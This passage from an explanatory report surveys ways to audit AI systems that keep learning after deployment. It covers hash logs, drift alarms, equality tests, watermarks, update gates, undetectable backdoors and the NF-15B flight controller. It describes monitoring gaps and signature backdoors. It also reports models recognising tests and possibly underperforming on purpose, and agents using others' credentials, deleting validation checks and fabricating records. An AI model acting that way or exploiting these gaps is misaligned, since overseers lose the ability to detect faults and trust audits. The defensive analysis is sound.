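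They compare these remainders block by block and average the results into a score. Two models count as related if their score is higher than any score between the reference model and independently trained ones. In a test on 45 pairs of small language models, all 21 related pairs scored higher than all 24 unrelated ones. The related models included some that the researchers had fine-tuned, compressed or stripped of up to 70 percent of their weights. The unrelated ones included models trained from scratch to imitate another model's outputs, which could easily be mistaken for descendants based on their behaviour. The method also correctly sorted ten public models into three descendants of Meta's LLaMA-2 and seven unrelated models of the same design.

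For an installation that learns, such a test could reveal that somebody has replaced the whole model with an unrelated one. It can reveal little else, because a poisoned descendant of the approved model would still pass. The score is also the same whichever of two states came first, so an auditor can't use it to reconstruct the order of the updates. If the installation learns only through an adapter or notes, an ordinary hash of the base model is a better test.

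### Private data, storage and weak devices

The data that local learners use is often private. To replay a household robot's update, an auditor might have to watch video of a family at home, and a law firm's assistant may have learned from confidential documents. The auditor could replay the update on the owner's premises or inside trusted hardware, or accept a zero-knowledge proof instead. The model itself may also be secret. Srivastava and colleagues note that a company with a closed model could use their method only with auditors it is willing to show the weights.

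A log that contains only hashes can still leak information. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating has two possible values, so anyone who sees its hash can hash both and see which one matches. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it and keeping that number private.

Deleting user data also conflicts with verifying updates. If the operator deletes a conversation at a user's request, the chain remains intact because it contains only a hash, but nobody can replay the update that used the conversation. The operator could keep the data for, say, 30 days while an auditor samples updates, then delete it. A problem discovered in the third month would then be much harder to investigate.

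Storage depends mostly on how much of the system learns. Berghoff estimates that a checkpoint of a network with about 134 million weights takes up to 1 gigabyte including its part of the hash tree, or 2 gigabytes if the training method keeps additional values for each weight. A robot that saved a checkpoint of such a network every night would need up to 730 gigabytes a year. Saving just an adapter with 20 million weights every night, at two bytes per weight, would take about 15 gigabytes a year.

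Exact replay can reduce these amounts, because the operator can recreate any checkpoint from the approved release and the logged data. The operator then needs to store only a checkpoint every month or so and a hash for every night in between, although each audit requires more computing. This doesn't work if replay is only approximate, since the errors grow with every step. The rounding records would also take up 730 gigabytes a year, at 20 megabytes per step and 100 steps a night, unless the operator deleted them after each audit.

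Weak devices can keep a hash chain but can't produce zero-knowledge proofs. Hashing a small model takes seconds, which is no trouble for a robot that updates once a night. Liao and colleagues used a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory for their proofs. A robot could send the work to a data centre, but whoever computes the proof has to see the data and the weights, so the owner would lose much of the privacy the proof was meant to protect. Assistants that run in a vendor's data centre don't have this problem, because the vendor already has the data.

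These assistants mostly learn by writing notes, which are the easiest kind of state to log because they are small and each entry in the chain can include a hash of the conversation that the note came from. Replaying the update means giving the same model the same conversation and asking it to write the note again. The new note may use different words, because a model's replies to identical requests can vary, but a person can read both notes and judge whether they mean the same thing.

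### When the history is correct and the result is bad

All these methods can pass an installation, such as the shop assistant, that has learned something harmful from genuine data. Berghoff says that verifying the training procedure doesn't show that the data was free of manipulation, and that the methods available in 2020 for finding poisoned data were unreliable against sophisticated attacks. Tan and colleagues also write that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors.

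A verified history still helps an investigator find the cause of such a failure. Suppose the shop discovers in December that its assistant, which passed its tests in January, refunds everybody. The investigator can restore the state from the middle of the year and test it. If that state behaves well, the fault appeared later, and the investigator next tests a state from the autumn. If the fault persisted after it appeared, about nine tests are enough to find on which of the 365 nights the assistant changed.

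The log for that night and the nights before it shows which ratings the assistant learned from. The shop can then restore the assistant to its last good state, remove the fraudulent ratings and retrain it on the rest.

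## Testing how each installation behaves now

An auditor who asked the shop's assistant for a few refunds could find out in a minute that it had started to refund everybody, which a verified log would not show. Tests of present behaviour do not depend on how an installation reached its current state, so they give the same results for the three copies with a weight of 0.86. They also work on an installation that has lost its log or never kept one. The auditor still needs something to compare the behaviour with, which can be the approved version, the installation's recent behaviour, other installations, or a fixed limit on what is acceptable.

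### Drift on a reference set

A reference set is a fixed collection of inputs, stored with the approved version's outputs. In Nagaraj's design, the firm and the validator choose it together when they approve the model, and for each input they record the probability of every possible output. The auditor later gives the same inputs to the installation and measures how far the probabilities have moved. For one input, the measure is

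$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that the approved version gives output $y$, and $q(y)$ is the probability that the present version does. The auditor adds up the results for all the inputs. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant for a refund a week after the deadline. The approved version refuses with probability 0.9 and pays with probability 0.1. If the present version refuses with probability 0.88, the drift is

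$$0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{0.88} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.12} \approx 0.002$$

using natural logarithms. If it refuses with probability 0.5, the drift is about 0.37. The second change in probability is 20 times as large as the first, but it produces more than 180 times as much drift.

Drift measures how much behaviour has changed, not whether it has improved. An assistant that now refuses with probability 0.98 has a drift of about 0.08, even though the shop might prefer the new behaviour.

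A language model has too many possible replies to sum over them all. The auditor can instead sample replies from the approved version, compute each reply's probability under both versions, and average the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. This requires access to the installation's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

The result also depends on which inputs are in the set, since drift on other inputs isn't measured. Nagaraj recommends covering the main ways inputs vary and adding extra inputs from high-risk areas, such as decisions with serious consequences. A larger set covers more but takes longer to run after every update.

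Nagaraj compared this measure with the distance between weights, using a simulated classifier with 24 weights and a reference set of 80 inputs. Each trial moved the weights the same distance twice, once along the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest, and once at right angles to it.

| Distance moved by the weights | Drift, at right angles to the gradient | Drift, along the gradient |
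|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0085 | 0.0194 |
| 0.3 | 0.0764 | 0.1764 |
| 0.5 | 0.2114 | 0.4935 |
| 1.0 | 0.8371 | 2.0040 |

Moving along the gradient caused between 2.28 and 2.39 times as much drift. An auditor who measured only the distance between weights would have rated the two changes equally risky. Nagaraj warns that the exact ratio depends on the model, the reference set and the directions chosen. Some changes in the weights have no effect. In this classifier, adding the same amount, however large, to every category's score leaves every output probability unchanged.

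### An alarm for drift that builds up

A robot that updates every night produces a new drift figure every night. An alarm that looks at each figure separately will miss a series of moderate changes, none of which is remarkable alone. Nagaraj uses a standard statistical method called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The auditor chooses an allowance $k$ for normal learning and a threshold $h$, then keeps a running score $C$, which starts at zero:

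$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + d_t - k)$$

Here $d_t$ is the drift in step $t$. Each step adds its drift minus the allowance, and the score never falls below zero, so a quiet month doesn't build up credit that could hide a later change. The alarm sounds when the score reaches $h$. With an allowance of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.10, five nights might look like this:

| Night | Drift | Drift minus allowance | Score |
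|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The alarm sounds on the fifth night, although no single night's drift came close to 0.10.

Nagaraj tested the method on the simulated classifier. The allowance was the level that honest learning stayed below in 95 percent of steps. The method raised no false alarms in 150 honest runs of 5,000 steps each. When a hidden drift began at step 50, the alarm sounded 7 steps later for the smallest of three drift sizes, 1 step later for the middle one, and immediately for the largest.

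In this design, $d_t$ compares each state with the one just before it, so adding up the steps does not give the distance from the approved version. For the classifier, moving the weights ten times as far produced about 100 times as much drift. Ten steps of 0.1 in the same direction, at right angles to the gradient, would each add about 0.0085, for a total of about 0.085. But the weights would then be 1.0 from their starting point, and the drift from the approved version would be about 0.84. The alarm above would still not go off, because every step was within the allowance.

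The sum can also be too high. If the classifier took one step and then reversed it, the two steps would add about 0.017 to the sum, even though the classifier would behave exactly as it did when approved.

Nagaraj describes the sum as a measure of activity, and separately proposes comparing the present state directly with the approved one. In a test with 40 inputs, this direct comparison detected 30 steps of learning at each of five learning rates, including one a hundred times slower than the fastest. An auditor needs both figures because the alarm reacts quickly to a sudden burst of change, while the direct comparison catches slow movement in one direction.

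### Testing whether two services run the same model

Often an auditor can see only the text that a service returns. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test for this situation. Their main concern was companies that rent out access to a public model and might quietly serve a cheaper version of it. The test works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy and to the service, and collects several replies to each.
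2. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word).
3. The auditor averages these counts for pairs from the trusted copy ($S_{AA}$), pairs from the service ($S_{BB}$) and mixed pairs ($S_{AB}$), then computes $S_{AA} + S_{BB} - 2S_{AB}$. The result should be close to zero if both run the same model.
4. To find out how large a result could arise by chance, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recomputes it. If the real result is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

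With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected a typical altered model about three times in four (a median power of 77.4 percent). The alterations included rounding the weights to fewer digits and adding a hidden statistical mark to the text. The test was much less likely to detect the mildest rounding, to 16 bits.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave replies that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. Some services differed from the original more than an entirely different model would have.

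The test can also detect learning. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 1,000 examples. After a single pass through them (42 training steps), the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

For an installation that is supposed to learn, this sensitivity is a drawback. If the auditor checks only whether its outputs have exactly the same distribution as the approved version's, every installation that learns legitimately will soon fail, as it would with a hash. More replies make the test better at detecting legitimate learning too. The test is still useful when an installation shouldn't be changing, such as between a robot's nightly updates. The statistic also estimates the size of a difference, so an auditor could set a tolerance above zero, which isn't possible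 with a hash.

*DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking a model's outputs when they vary at random, describes a later method by Zhu and colleagues. For each prompt, the auditor takes one reply from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then ranks the service's reply among them by probability under the trusted copy. If the service runs the same model, every rank should be equally likely. The auditor needs probabilities from the trusted copy but only text from the service.

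Matching tokens is a crude way to judge behaviour, because "Refund approved" and "Refund refused" share half their words, while two polite refusals may share none. Gao and colleagues' method also works with other measures of similarity, including whether each answer passes an automatic check. The shop could count two replies as similar if both approve the refund or both refuse it. The test would then detect changes in the refund rate but not in wording.

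The auditor can also test against a fixed limit instead of making a comparison. Suppose an assistant is allowed to comply with at most 0.5 percent of harmful requests. An assistant exactly at this limit would refuse 598 randomly chosen harmful requests in a row about 5 percent of the time, since $0.995^{598} \approx 0.05$. The auditor therefore needs about 600 refusals in a row to be 95 percent confident that the assistant is within the limit. Testing 10,000 installations once each would take about 6 million requests, and any installation could exceed the limit after its next update.

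### A watermark meant to survive retraining

In *Deep Learning model integrity checking mechanism using watermarking technique*, Hoque, Riya and Sun (2023) proposed a check that would still work after the model learned more. The owner generates random inputs with random labels, trains the model to give those labels, and keeps the inputs and labels as a secret key. To check the model later, the owner tests it on the key. A model that has learned the key should score well, while a substitute should do little better than guess.

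Hoque and colleagues tried this on a model that classifies water as safe or unsafe to drink. With a key of ten examples, a model without the watermark already got 84 percent of the labels right, so the key could hardly identify a watermarked model. With 100 examples, that score fell to 63 percent, but accuracy at classifying water also fell, from 67 to 61 percent. They say the watermark survives further training, but they don't test this claim, since they report results only for the length of the key and the amount of training used to embed the watermark.

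Even a watermark that survived would show only that the installation descends from the marked model, not that its behaviour is acceptable. Hoque and colleagues had in mind an attacker who trains a similar model and swaps it for the real one. A mark robust enough to survive a year of honest learning will probably also survive a week of fraudulent ratings.

Later methods can detect a substitution without planting anything in the model. Gao and colleagues' test uses the model's outputs, and Thakur and Khoury's ancestry test uses its weights.

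### Comparing installations with each other

A vendor with thousands of installations can compare each one with the rest. Suppose 10,000 warehouse robots take the same reference test every morning. After six months, nearly all have drifted from the approved version by 0.2 to 0.4, and one has drifted by 3. The other robots provide an estimate of how much drift normal learning causes, which nobody could have calculated in advance, so the vendor has good reason to inspect the outlier.

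Comparing installations with one another is fairest when they do similar work, since a robot in a cold store may behave unusually for good reasons. The comparison fails when the whole fleet develops the same fault at a similar pace. If honest users everywhere gradually weaken CodeBot's refusals at about the same rate, no copy will stand out.

The vendor can separately watch for changes shared across installations. In one of Nagaraj's designs, an installation reports only when its behaviour has drifted by a set amount since its last report. In a simulation of 500 learning steps, a frozen model sent no reports, a slow learner sent 29 and a fast one sent 128. Nagaraj suggests that if many installations suddenly start reporting more often, they may be undergoing a shared change that monitoring each model individually would be slow to reveal.

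Testing a large fleet also produces many false alarms, even when the test's error rate is low. If a vendor tests 10,000 installations a day and the test wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy ones, it produces about 100 false alarms a day. If ten installations are faulty and the test catches eight, only about 7 percent of the alarms are genuine. The 5 percent false-alarm rate that Gao and colleagues used would produce about 500 false alarms a day.

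The same problem affects the cumulative-sum alarm. Nagaraj suggests a threshold at which a healthy model causes one false alarm every 250 business days. That is easily manageable for a bank with one such model, but a vendor with 10,000 would have 40 false alarms every business day.

A second test removes most of these false alarms. If the vendor retests the 100 flagged installations with fresh prompts, and the results are independent, only about one healthy installation will fail again. But the retest will also clear some faulty installations, because a test that catches 80 percent of faults will catch the same fault twice only 64 percent of the time.

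Retesting rules out only alarms caused by chance. If a robot behaves unusually because its warehouse is unusual, it will fail the second test for the same reason, so a person will have to look at what it has learned.

### Checking the mechanism behind a refusal

An auditor with access to a model's internal activity can also check whether the mechanism that produces a safe answer is still there. At approval, the auditor could run harmful and harmless requests through the model, record the activity in each layer, and train a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of request apart. After the installation has learned from use, the auditor would run the same requests again and check whether the classifier still works.

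Measuring the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests might give an early warning. That difference may start to shrink while the model still refuses every harmful test request, and another month of learning could then lead it to comply with some of them.

But the model also has to act on its recognition that a request is harmful. The models that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned would have passed a check for recognition alone. The auditor should therefore also test whether recognition affects refusal, for example by altering the internal activity that marks a request as harmful and measuring whether the model becomes more or less likely to refuse.

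A failed check can also be misleading, because learning may move the relevant activity to a different place or form, so that the old classifier stops working even though the model refuses as reliably as before. For assistants that learn through notes, the auditor has to run the check with the notes loaded, since notes alone can weaken refusals, as they did in Shao and colleagues' coding agent.

### Rare triggers and hidden backdoors

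Nagaraj proves that monitoring with any finite resolution misses some small drift. The recommended remedy is to inspect the weights directly from time to time, and more often if hidden changes could build up quickly.

Tests can also miss larger changes that affect only a few inputs. If an installation misbehaves on one request in a million, 10,000 randomly chosen tests have only about a 1 percent chance of including such a request. An attacker can choose a trigger that is even rarer.

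*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no feasible test can detect certain backdoors. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly adds a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The model approves any loan with a valid signature, so the company can sell applicants the right digits.

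Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can add to any classifier a backdoor that no one else can trigger without forging a digital signature. As long as forgery is infeasible, a bank could test a backdoored model for years without finding an application on which it differs from the same model without the backdoor.

This first result covers auditors who can only query the model. The second covers auditors who also have the weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of model, both built on random features. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and manipulates only the random numbers.

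The first result assumes only that some secure signature scheme exists. If researchers break one scheme, an attacker can use another, so the US National Security Agency's recent guidance against certain signing methods doesn't undermine the result. The second assumes that two mathematical problems are hard, one about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and one about finding a hidden pattern in random data. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and a good enough algorithm for either would remove the guarantee that depends on it.

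The results are most worrying when the attacker controls the training, as a vendor or contractor might. An attacker who can only feed bad data to an installation is in a weaker position. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through data would probably not be undetectable in their strict sense, because statistical methods can detect traces of the poisoned examples. Such backdoors could still be hard to find in practice.

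Goldwasser and colleagues consider three defences that don't require finding the backdoor. The first is to verify the training, with the verifier supplying the random numbers or checking how they were generated. This works if the company only provides computing power, but is much harder if the client also relies on the company's expertise.

The second is to train the model further in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. An installation that keeps learning undergoes further training anyway, but the signature backdoor can be built to survive it, so an installation might learn for years and still contain the backdoor.

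The third is to add random noise to every input, which can spoil a signature hidden in small details. The defender has to know roughly how large the hidden alterations are. An attacker who knows what noise to expect can design around it, and too much noise makes the model useless. Some of the same researchers continued this line of work in a 2025 paper on removing backdoors without detecting them, which *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites.

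For triggers without cryptographic protection, an active search is better than random testing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes one such method, adversarial auditing, in which AI agents use a large amount of computing to look for failures. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the agents have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that were in the way, and made up records without telling the user. Such a search takes too much computing to repeat after every update of every installation, so a vendor would have to reserve it for a sample, or for installations that less intensive tests had flagged.

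### Systems that recognise tests

Test results are useful only if the system behaves the same way outside the test. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

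*Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, September) reports that Anthropic has said its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might deliberately do badly on it, for example to improve its chances of release.

Models can behave less safely in a test than in real work, even when they often recognize the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar real work. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it encounters during a long task. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

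A model's belief about what the test measured seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. When models correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time. In a further experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, whereas naming the right or wrong objective moved the results strongly in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

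A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at first seems to conflict with this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model took an improper shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. But the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's explanation. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

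Measuring drift partly avoids this problem. If the approved version and the present one both detect the test and react in the same way, the effect cancels out when the auditor compares them. It doesn't if learning has changed how well the installation detects tests or what it infers they measure. The auditor would then record drift that doesn't occur in real use, or miss drift that does.

More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI paper, takes real conversations with identifying details removed and has the new model continue them. A vendor could do the same for each installation by giving recent requests from that installation's users to both the approved version and the current one. This would also test the installation on the work it actually does, although the auditor would need permission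 to use the conversations.

Replaying conversations is only a partial solution. Infobae reports that OpenAI warns a model may detect inconsistencies in simulated tool replies. OpenAI also says that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

The operator can avoid artificial settings by monitoring real use. If the shop's assistant paid 5 percent of refund requests in January and 60 percent in June, the shop would know without a test that something had changed. But the requests will have changed too, and a batch of faulty kettles could produce the same rise. To find out how much of the rise came from learning, the shop would have to give June's requests to January's version of the assistant.

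### Tests that become training data

An installation that learns from its conversations may also learn from an auditor's tests. Suppose an auditor sends an assistant the same 200 harmful requests every night, and the assistant saves a note each time a refusal goes well. After a few weeks, it may refuse all 200 because of its notes but still comply when the same requests are reworded. A badly designed test can also do direct harm. If the auditor rates detailed answers highly, the assistant may learn to give everyone more detail.

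The simplest precaution is to copy the installation's state, test the copy with learning switched off, then delete the copy. The auditor needs to confirm that the copy matches the working system, and can do this with an ordinary hash if the system isn't updating at the time.

This doesn't help if the operator deliberately trains the system on the test questions. Nagaraj therefore recommends that the validator keep a second set of inputs secret from the firm. Even a secret set can leak if the firm works out which requests are tests, so Nagaraj also suggests replacing the inputs regularly. The validator can calculate reference values for new inputs at any time by running the approved version, as long as somebody has kept the original file.

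Using both sets also helps the validator detect such training. If an installation's drift is 0.05 on the inputs the firm knows and 0.9 on equally difficult inputs it doesn't know, somebody has probably trained the installation on the known set.

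## Restricting what may change and approving each change

Testing every state of every installation takes a lot of work, and some faults escape the tests anyway. A designer can shrink the problem by deciding in advance what learning may change, who has to approve a change, and what the changed system may do. All such designs contain a part that doesn't learn, such as a frozen model, an approval gate or a spending limit, and an ordinary hash check still works on that part. The value of that check depends on how much the fixed part guarantees about the rest of the system.

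### Freezing part of the system

A vendor can divide an installation into two parts. The first part holds the base model, the learning program and the safety code. The vendor hashes and signs it, and the machine can't write to it. The second holds everything the installation learns, as an adapter or a store of notes. An inspector who wants to know what learning has changed only has to examine this small file, and an owner who is unhappy with the result can delete it to restore the approved system exactly.

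It is tempting to conclude that a system with a safe, frozen base model will stay safe. The one-weight model shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose the weight is frozen at 1.0 and learning adjusts only an adapter weight $a$, so that the prediction is

$$(1.0 + a)\,x$$

If $a$ reaches −1.4, the hash of the frozen weight still matches, but the model predicts −0.4 for the input 1, which is what the attacker with the misleading example wanted.

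Experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Shao and colleagues found that large models also behave this way: an adapter or a set of notes was enough to weaken refusals while the base weights stayed fixed. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) therefore treats the model and everything that helps select its actions, including memory, skills and tools, as a single unit. Its test is whether the changed component can influence an action that needs permission.

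Frozen safety code gives a much better guarantee if it runs after the learner. Suppose the shop's payment system contains a fixed filter that rejects any refund above $50. The filter works whatever the assistant has learned, because the assistant can only send it requests. Safety training inside the base model can't check the final output in this way, because the adapter's contribution is added to the base model's own before any answer comes out. The filter's guarantee holds only if every payment passes through it, the assistant can't edit it, and it correctly recognises what each request will do.

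The designer can also limit the learned part. If the adapter weight must stay between −0.1 and 0.1, every prediction stays within 10 percent of the approved one, whatever state the copy reaches.

### Quarantine and rollback

When learning has to be free to change behaviour, the operator can hold each update back until somebody has tested it:

1. The installation goes on working in its current state while the learning program prepares a candidate in quarantine, where it can't reach customers or real tools.
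2. A tester that the learner doesn't control runs behavioural tests on the candidate.
3. If the candidate passes, the tester signs its hash together with a version number.
4. The installation switches to the new state in one step.
5. The operator keeps the old state and goes back to it if a problem appears later.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol that includes steps like these for agents that rewrite their own code. A candidate can't approve itself, and it can't get around this rule by having several certifiers under the same control vouch for it. The switch happens in a single step because a crash halfway through could otherwise leave two versions acting at once. When Zhu and Wang killed the process at 16 different points during a switch, it recovered to the complete old state 12 times and to the complete new state the other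 four times.

Restoring an earlier state is risky because the state keeps its valid signature even if it lacks a later safety correction. Zhu and Wang treat a restored state as a new one that needs fresh approval, even if every byte matches the old version. They also carry over past spending, so if an agent has used $90 of a $100 budget and the operator restores yesterday's copy, the copy has $10 left. A rollback cannot recall an email or a payment, so it is much better to catch a bad update in quarantine.

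The gate will sometimes make mistakes, and a system that keeps learning gives it many opportunities. Suppose the tests wrongly pass 5 percent of unacceptable candidates. An assistant that has begun to learn from fraudulent ratings may produce an unacceptable candidate every night. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through within 30 nights is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

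The operator should therefore stop the learning after a failure and find the cause, because discarding the candidate and trying again the next night mostly gives another candidate with the same fault a chance to pass.

### Certifying a property instead of a hash

The tester's signature means that somebody examined the new state and found that it met a requirement, not that the state matches anything the vendor shipped. *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (Sadeghi and Stüble, 2004) proposes the same kind of check for ordinary computers and criticises the industry's standard form of attestation, in which a machine reports hashes of the software it runs. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) objects that this reveals the machine's configuration to whoever asks. A website could use the information to turn away customers with a rival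 company's operating system, and an attacker could use it to look for known weaknesses.

In property-based attestation, a trusted party examines a configuration and certifies that it has a property, for example that it keeps different users' data apart. The machine then proves to a remote party that its configuration has the property, without revealing the configuration's details. *Property-based Remote Attestation* (Bechtold, 2005) describes this as a two-way translation between required properties and concrete configurations.

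For a system that learns, the property could be that it complies with at most 0.5 percent of harmful requests. A bank could then accept thousands of assistants that had learned different things, as long as each had a certificate showing that it met this limit. This fits the purpose of verification much better than requiring identical files.

But each certificate still refers to a particular configuration, which the hardware identifies by its hash. The certifier, rather than the party that checks, now keeps the long list of acceptable hashes. This works well for ordinary software, because the certifier examines a release once and millions of machines use the result. A system that learns locally needs a separate certificate for every installation, and a certificate doesn't apply to the states that later learning produces.

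A certifier could avoid the repetition by proving a property for a range of states. In the one-weight model with the limited adapter, the certifier examines the limit once, and each installation then needs only evidence that it enforces the limit. For large models, the provable range might be too narrow to be useful, as with Shang and colleagues' limits on the size of a weight change.

### What certifying every update would cost

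Signing a hash costs almost nothing, so nearly all the expense is in the testing. Suppose a company has 10,000 installations and each certificate requires the 600 harmful requests needed to check a 0.5 percent limit. Assume also that each request costs a tenth of a cent, a person spends five minutes on each update, and a full-time reviewer works 1,800 hours a year. The prices are illustrative, but the proportions between the rows don't depend on them.

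| How often each installation updates | Certificates a year | Cost of test requests | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 120,000 | $72,000 | 6 |
| Weekly | 520,000 | $312,000 | 24 |
| Daily | 3.65 million | $2.19 million | 169 |
| After each of 50 conversations a day | 182.5 million | $109.5 million | 8,449 |

Human attention is the larger problem. Two reviewers would be enough if they looked only at the 1 percent of daily updates that automatic tests found suspicious, but they would then see only the kinds of fault that the tests could find. The 600 requests also check only one limit, and a real certificate would probably need to cover several.

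Reviewing changes in weekly or monthly batches reduces the work proportionally, but users have to wait for the changes. A team that corrects its coding assistant on the first of the month might see the same mistake until the thirtieth. If the system can reliably distinguish harmless preferences from new skills, an operator could reasonably let preferences take effect at once and hold new skills for the monthly review.

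### A fixed controller that can take over

Another approach limits the harm that any learned state can do, since nobody will examine them all. The learner controls the machine in normal conditions. A simple monitor that doesn't learn hands control to an equally simple backup when the machine leaves a region that the designers consider safe. Engineers can test the monitor and the backup thoroughly, sign them, and check their hashes for as long as the machine is in service.

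The monitor has to act while the backup can still recover. A warehouse robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, or 2.2 metres if the monitor takes a tenth of a second to react. If the monitor waits until the robot is 1 metre from a person, the robot can't stop in time.

NASA faced this problem with a neural network that learned in flight to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. It installed the network in a heavily modified F-15 fighter. Conventional software calculated how to move the control surfaces in response to the pilot's stick. When the aircraft didn't respond as intended, the network added a correction, which was a weighted sum of a few measurements. The network had 23 weights for pitch, roll and yaw, and could adjust them 80 times a second until the error was small enough.

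The network ran on a single computer, whereas the main flight control system had four redundant channels. The worst likely failure, according to Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, was a runaway command that moved a control surface rapidly to one side and held it there. The project placed limits at several points:

| What the system monitored | Limit | Response |
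|---|---|---|
| The errors that drove learning | A "dead zone", 120 percent of the errors seen in moderately aggressive flight without a fault | No learning from smaller errors |
| The learned weights | A fixed maximum size | The weight stopped at the limit |
| The network's commands | A moving window, with fixed outer limits | Slow the command, pause learning, then switch to conventional control |
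| The aircraft's flight | Ranges for speed, altitude, angles, turning rates and acceleration | Switch to conventional control |

The engineers first relied on the limits in the last row. When they inserted a runaway pitch command in testing, the monitor switched the network off at 6 g, six times the normal force of gravity, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the acceleration never reached the limit, so the monitor didn't react.

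They then added the moving window, which they called a floating limiter. The window slowly follows the network's command, and the network can make fast corrections in either direction within it. A command that keeps moving in one direction soon reaches the edge, where the limiter slows it to the speed of the window and stops the network from learning. If the command stays at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the conventional software takes over. With this limiter, the same runaway command produced a peak of about 2.3 g.

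To check the limiter, Larson and colleagues simulated demanding manoeuvres and inserted a runaway command at half-second intervals, which took 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre. If a run put more than 80 percent of the maximum design load on any part of the airframe, they didn't fly that manoeuvre without further analysis. This took far less work than certifying each learned state, because the number of runs depended on the manoeuvres rather than on how many sets of weights the network might learn.

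The limiter also raised false alarms. With the largest simulated faults, when a pilot would most want the network's help, the limiter sometimes switched it off almost as soon as it engaged.

### What the flight tests found

In 2006, two pilots flew the NF-15B in formation while software simulated a fault by fixing the position of the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. On a handling scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), they gave ratings of 2 and 3 without the fault. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that learning brought no consistent improvement with the fault. It generally improved the response in pitch, but one pilot began to over-correct in roll, so the aircraft rocked from side to side. That pilot rated precise control in roll at 7 in two of three tests.

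Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking mainly to one weight, which fed the roll command into pitch. A larger value of a second weight would have stopped the rocking, but the network never learned that value because the roll errors were too small to leave the dead zone, even while the aircraft was rocking. The engineers had added the dead zone to prevent over-learning.

The other pilot flew the same aircraft with the same simulated faults and had no such trouble, because the network had learned different weights. The pilots' habits probably contributed, since both had adapted to the fault by moving the stick diagonally without noticing, which changed the errors the network learned from. Differences like those between installations can therefore appear on a single aircraft, in a network with 23 weights, within a minute or two of flight.

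The rocking didn't trip the safety monitors. According to project slides by Bosworth, *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, the only safety disengagements came after very aggressive movements by the pilots. There was also a mathematical proof that the network's errors and weights would stay within bounds. But an oscillation can stay within those bounds, without tripping the monitors, and still make an aircraft hard to fly.

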